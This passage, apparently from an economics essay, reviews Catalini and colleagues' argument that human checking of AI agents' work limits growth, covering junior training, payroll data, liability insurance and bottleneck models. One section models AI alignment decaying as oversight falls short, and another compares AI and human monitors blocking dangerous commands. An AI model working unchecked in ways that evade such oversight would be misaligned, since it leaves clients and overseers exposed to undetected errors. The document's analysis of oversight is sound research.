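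This effect does not necessarily worsen the shortage of checking. Catalini and colleagues point out that records of past errors also make checking cheaper by showing reviewers where to look. An agent trained on experts' corrections should also make fewer mistakes.

### Whether firms will still train juniors

Firms are reluctant to pay for training that a rival can exploit by hiring the trained worker. They therefore recover much of the expense from the routine work juniors do. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income. But AI may also make a trained lawyer more productive, which would raise the profit from training one. In Kellogg Insight (2026), Luis Rayo, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School,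 calls these opposing effects "a race between the two."

In the model in *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025), training remains at least as profitable as it was before AI if the "expertise leverage ratio" is above $e$, or about 2.72. The revised version defines this ratio as the output of a fully trained worker divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the novice produces $50 of work an hour, the trained worker must produce at least $136. If the ratio is lower, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make training collapse.

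Even if the number of junior jobs stays the same, juniors may learn less. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which novices acquire the skill of whichever expert they work beside. Suppose a leading expert used to need five juniors for a project and now needs three. The other two find jobs with weaker experts and later become weaker mentors. Output rises immediately, but growth can slow. The effect on growth reverses if automation also saves the expert enough supervision time to run two projects, with six juniors in total. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better.

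The best current data on junior jobs come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses US payroll records covering several million workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The difference came from reduced hiring rather than more people leaving, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them.

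Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive, not causal, so Catalini and colleagues go too far in citing an earlier version of the paper as direct evidence of the missing junior loop. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller divergence. In one comparison, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth, but the gap was only nine points after the researchers allowed for differences in education between occupations. The data also cover jobs, not skills, so they don't show whether today's juniors will be worse at checking work in ten years.

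### How much depends on the assumptions

Catalini and colleagues do not estimate any of the quantities in their model, and its predictions vary widely with the values one chooses. For example, they assume that alignment declines as the measurability gap widens, and that human oversight counteracts this. In the long run alignment settles at

$$\tau^* = \frac{T_{nm}}{T_{nm} + \eta\,\Delta m},$$

where $T_{nm}$ is the share of time people spend on oversight, $\Delta m$ is the gap when it is positive, and $\eta$ is how sensitive alignment is to it. With 10% of time on oversight and a gap of 0.4, alignment is 83% if $\eta$ is 0.05 and 33% if it is 0.5. Nobody has measured $\eta$.

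The model also counts unchecked work as adding nothing to output. Imagine that agents write 1,000 market reports, people check 600, and 90% of the other 400 are good. The model leaves out 360 useful reports. That is reasonable only if each of the 40 bad reports does at least nine times as much harm as each good one provides in benefit. This might be true of medical diagnoses but is unlikely for meeting notes. At the software company that doubled its output, the amount of code that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, yet programmers did not reverse a larger share of changes, so much of that code was presumably useful.

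The formula for $c_H$ gives the same cost of checking however rarely an agent makes mistakes, but there is less reason to check an agent that makes fewer. If a mistaken forecast costs a client $10,000 and the agent makes one in every 1,000 forecasts, the average loss is $10 per forecast. A firm is then sensible not to spend $900 checking each one, whoever pays for the loss. Catalini and colleagues let firms choose a smaller budget when alignment is better, but they expect alignment to deteriorate without more oversight. So far, error rates have mostly fallen. On OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, the share of acceptable drafts more than doubled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, although graders could have missed faults that take years to show.

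In the model, AI tools can make human checking cheaper, for example by making an agent's behaviour easier to inspect. But Catalini and colleagues expect AI that replaces human checkers to create false confidence, because it is likely to share the agent's blind spots. That risk is real, but AI checkers should be compared with the checking people actually do. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, an AI classifier blocked 89% of them, while people blocked 14%.

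The emphasis on human checking is also partly a matter of definition. Catalini and colleagues count any test a program can run as part of doing the work, which leaves human checkers only what no program can test. They accept that agents can safely do tasks with reliable tests, such as proving theorems. The practical disagreement is about how quickly such tests will spread to the rest of the economy.

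### Track records, warranties and insurance

Firms can sometimes judge an agent by its results instead of inspecting its work. In the example, the aluminium forecast costs $900 to check because its outcome isn't known for 90 days. But a firm that issues 100 such forecasts a week will know after a year how about 3,900 of them turned out, without an expert having to read them. This record is useful only if the agent and its tasks stay much the same, and it provides little evidence about disasters that happen once in a decade.

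A supplier can also promise to pay for mistakes. If errors are rare enough, paying for the occasional one is cheaper than reviewing every report. Under such a warranty, the supplier, who knows the agent best, decides whether to review the reports, and clients don't each have to check them.

Catalini and colleagues expect such guarantees to become a major business, which they call Liability-as-a-Service. AI companies would compete on how well they can insure results, since all of them could produce the work cheaply. Without guarantees, buyers may be unable to tell checked work from unchecked work, and the cheaper unchecked work may drive checked work out of the market. Catalini and colleagues therefore want governments to impose strict liability or require insurance, which would give firms a reason to spend more on checking.

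Insurance reduces the number of inspections but still needs some human judgement, because an insurer has to estimate how often an agent fails and somebody has to decide whether a claim is valid. Catalini and colleagues predict that the best experts will gather in a few large firms that can bear the risk. Insurance also works badly when nobody can trace a loss to the agent that caused it, or when many copies of one agent fail together and the claims exceed the insurer's capital. Compensation cannot replace prevention when the harm is a death or a leaked secret.

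### Bottlenecks in economic growth

The claim that checking limits growth belongs to a wider debate about "weak links", tasks that hold back everything that depends on them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model output as

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

where $Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that the economy performs, and $\sigma$ is how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set $\sigma$ below 1, so even unlimited amounts of most tasks leave total output finite.

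Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives their value of $\sigma$ as 0.2. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks of equal size, AI performs 99 of them without limit, and the last is human checking. If the amount of checking stays the same, output rises only 3.2-fold. If everyone whose work AI took over switched to checking and did it equally well, checking would increase 100-fold and output 316-fold. How much checking limits output therefore depends heavily on how many people can learn to do it, which is why the missing junior loop matters so much to Catalini and colleagues' argument.

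Jones and Tonetti's own model covers human work in general, not checking in particular. They estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, productivity in the US private business sector would have grown 87% less by 2023. In their model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. To measure which tasks firms had automated, they relied on answers from ChatGPT's Deep Research, a step they call heroic.

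*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing forward its risks. Nearly every link has to improve before growth accelerates much, but damage to a single link, such as the financial system, can be very harmful, and unchecked work could cause such damage.

Daron Acemoglu is also sceptical of rapid growth. He estimated that AI would raise total productivity by less than 0.53% over ten years, partly because many tasks have no objective measure of success that AI could learn from (Acemoglu 2025, as reported by Catalini and colleagues). In a reply cited by Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel (2024) changed some of his assumptions and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year. Both estimates predate the current generation of agents.

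Pascual Restrepo (2025) expects AI eventually to do every task that is essential for growth. Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of doing a little more of it, also grows without limit. In this model, once computing can do all such tasks, growth no longer depends on people. Catalini and colleagues reply that people would still have to check the results. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) objects instead that some physical work may remain a bottleneck, so growth could disappoint even if checking were free.

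Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that growth models like Jones and Tonetti's leave out much of what is new about AI. In their model, new ideas improve all tasks, but companies have strong reasons to direct research at whatever is holding them back. If checking becomes the most expensive part of AI work, a tool that halves checking time will be very profitable. Coey also suggests modelling AI systems as digital workers whose number can grow quickly, and letting AI make people more productive at the tasks they keep. Bayesian Investor thinks the disagreement comes from different expectations of how general AI will be, and notes that the slow growth Jones finds is due almost entirely to the low value of $\sigma$, not to slow automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on how AI affects research and development, cites a model in which growth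 can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

These replies are strongest for checks that take a lot of reading, which better tools can shorten. They are weaker where the outcome is slow to appear, since no tool can observe a drug's 20-year effects in less than 20 years. Better predictions could still reduce the need to wait.

### Data that would distinguish the views

If human checking is becoming the main bottleneck, experienced reviewers' pay should rise faster than that of similar workers who don't check AI output, and checking should take a growing share of what firms spend on AI work. Higher pay alone would not be enough evidence, because AI might be raising experts' pay by making them more productive.

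Researchers could learn more from error records by separating work whose outcome shows quickly, such as code that crashes, from work whose outcome takes years, such as building design. Catalini and colleagues' theory predicts that unchecked work and later losses will grow together in the slow group. If their critics are right, firms will check less in both groups while losses per task continue to fall. Insurers could supply some of this evidence. If premiums fall for agents' work that no person has reviewed, and claims stay low long enough to include slow failures, that would suggest that warranties and track records can replace inspection.

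To monitor the supply of checkers, Ide recommends tracking which firms and mentors juniors go to, as well as how many find jobs. Researchers could also give the same work, containing known errors, to people who trained before and after their employers adopted AI, and compare how many errors each group finds. If experience changes as slowly as in the example above, a first test in 2027 would serve mainly as a baseline for later ones.
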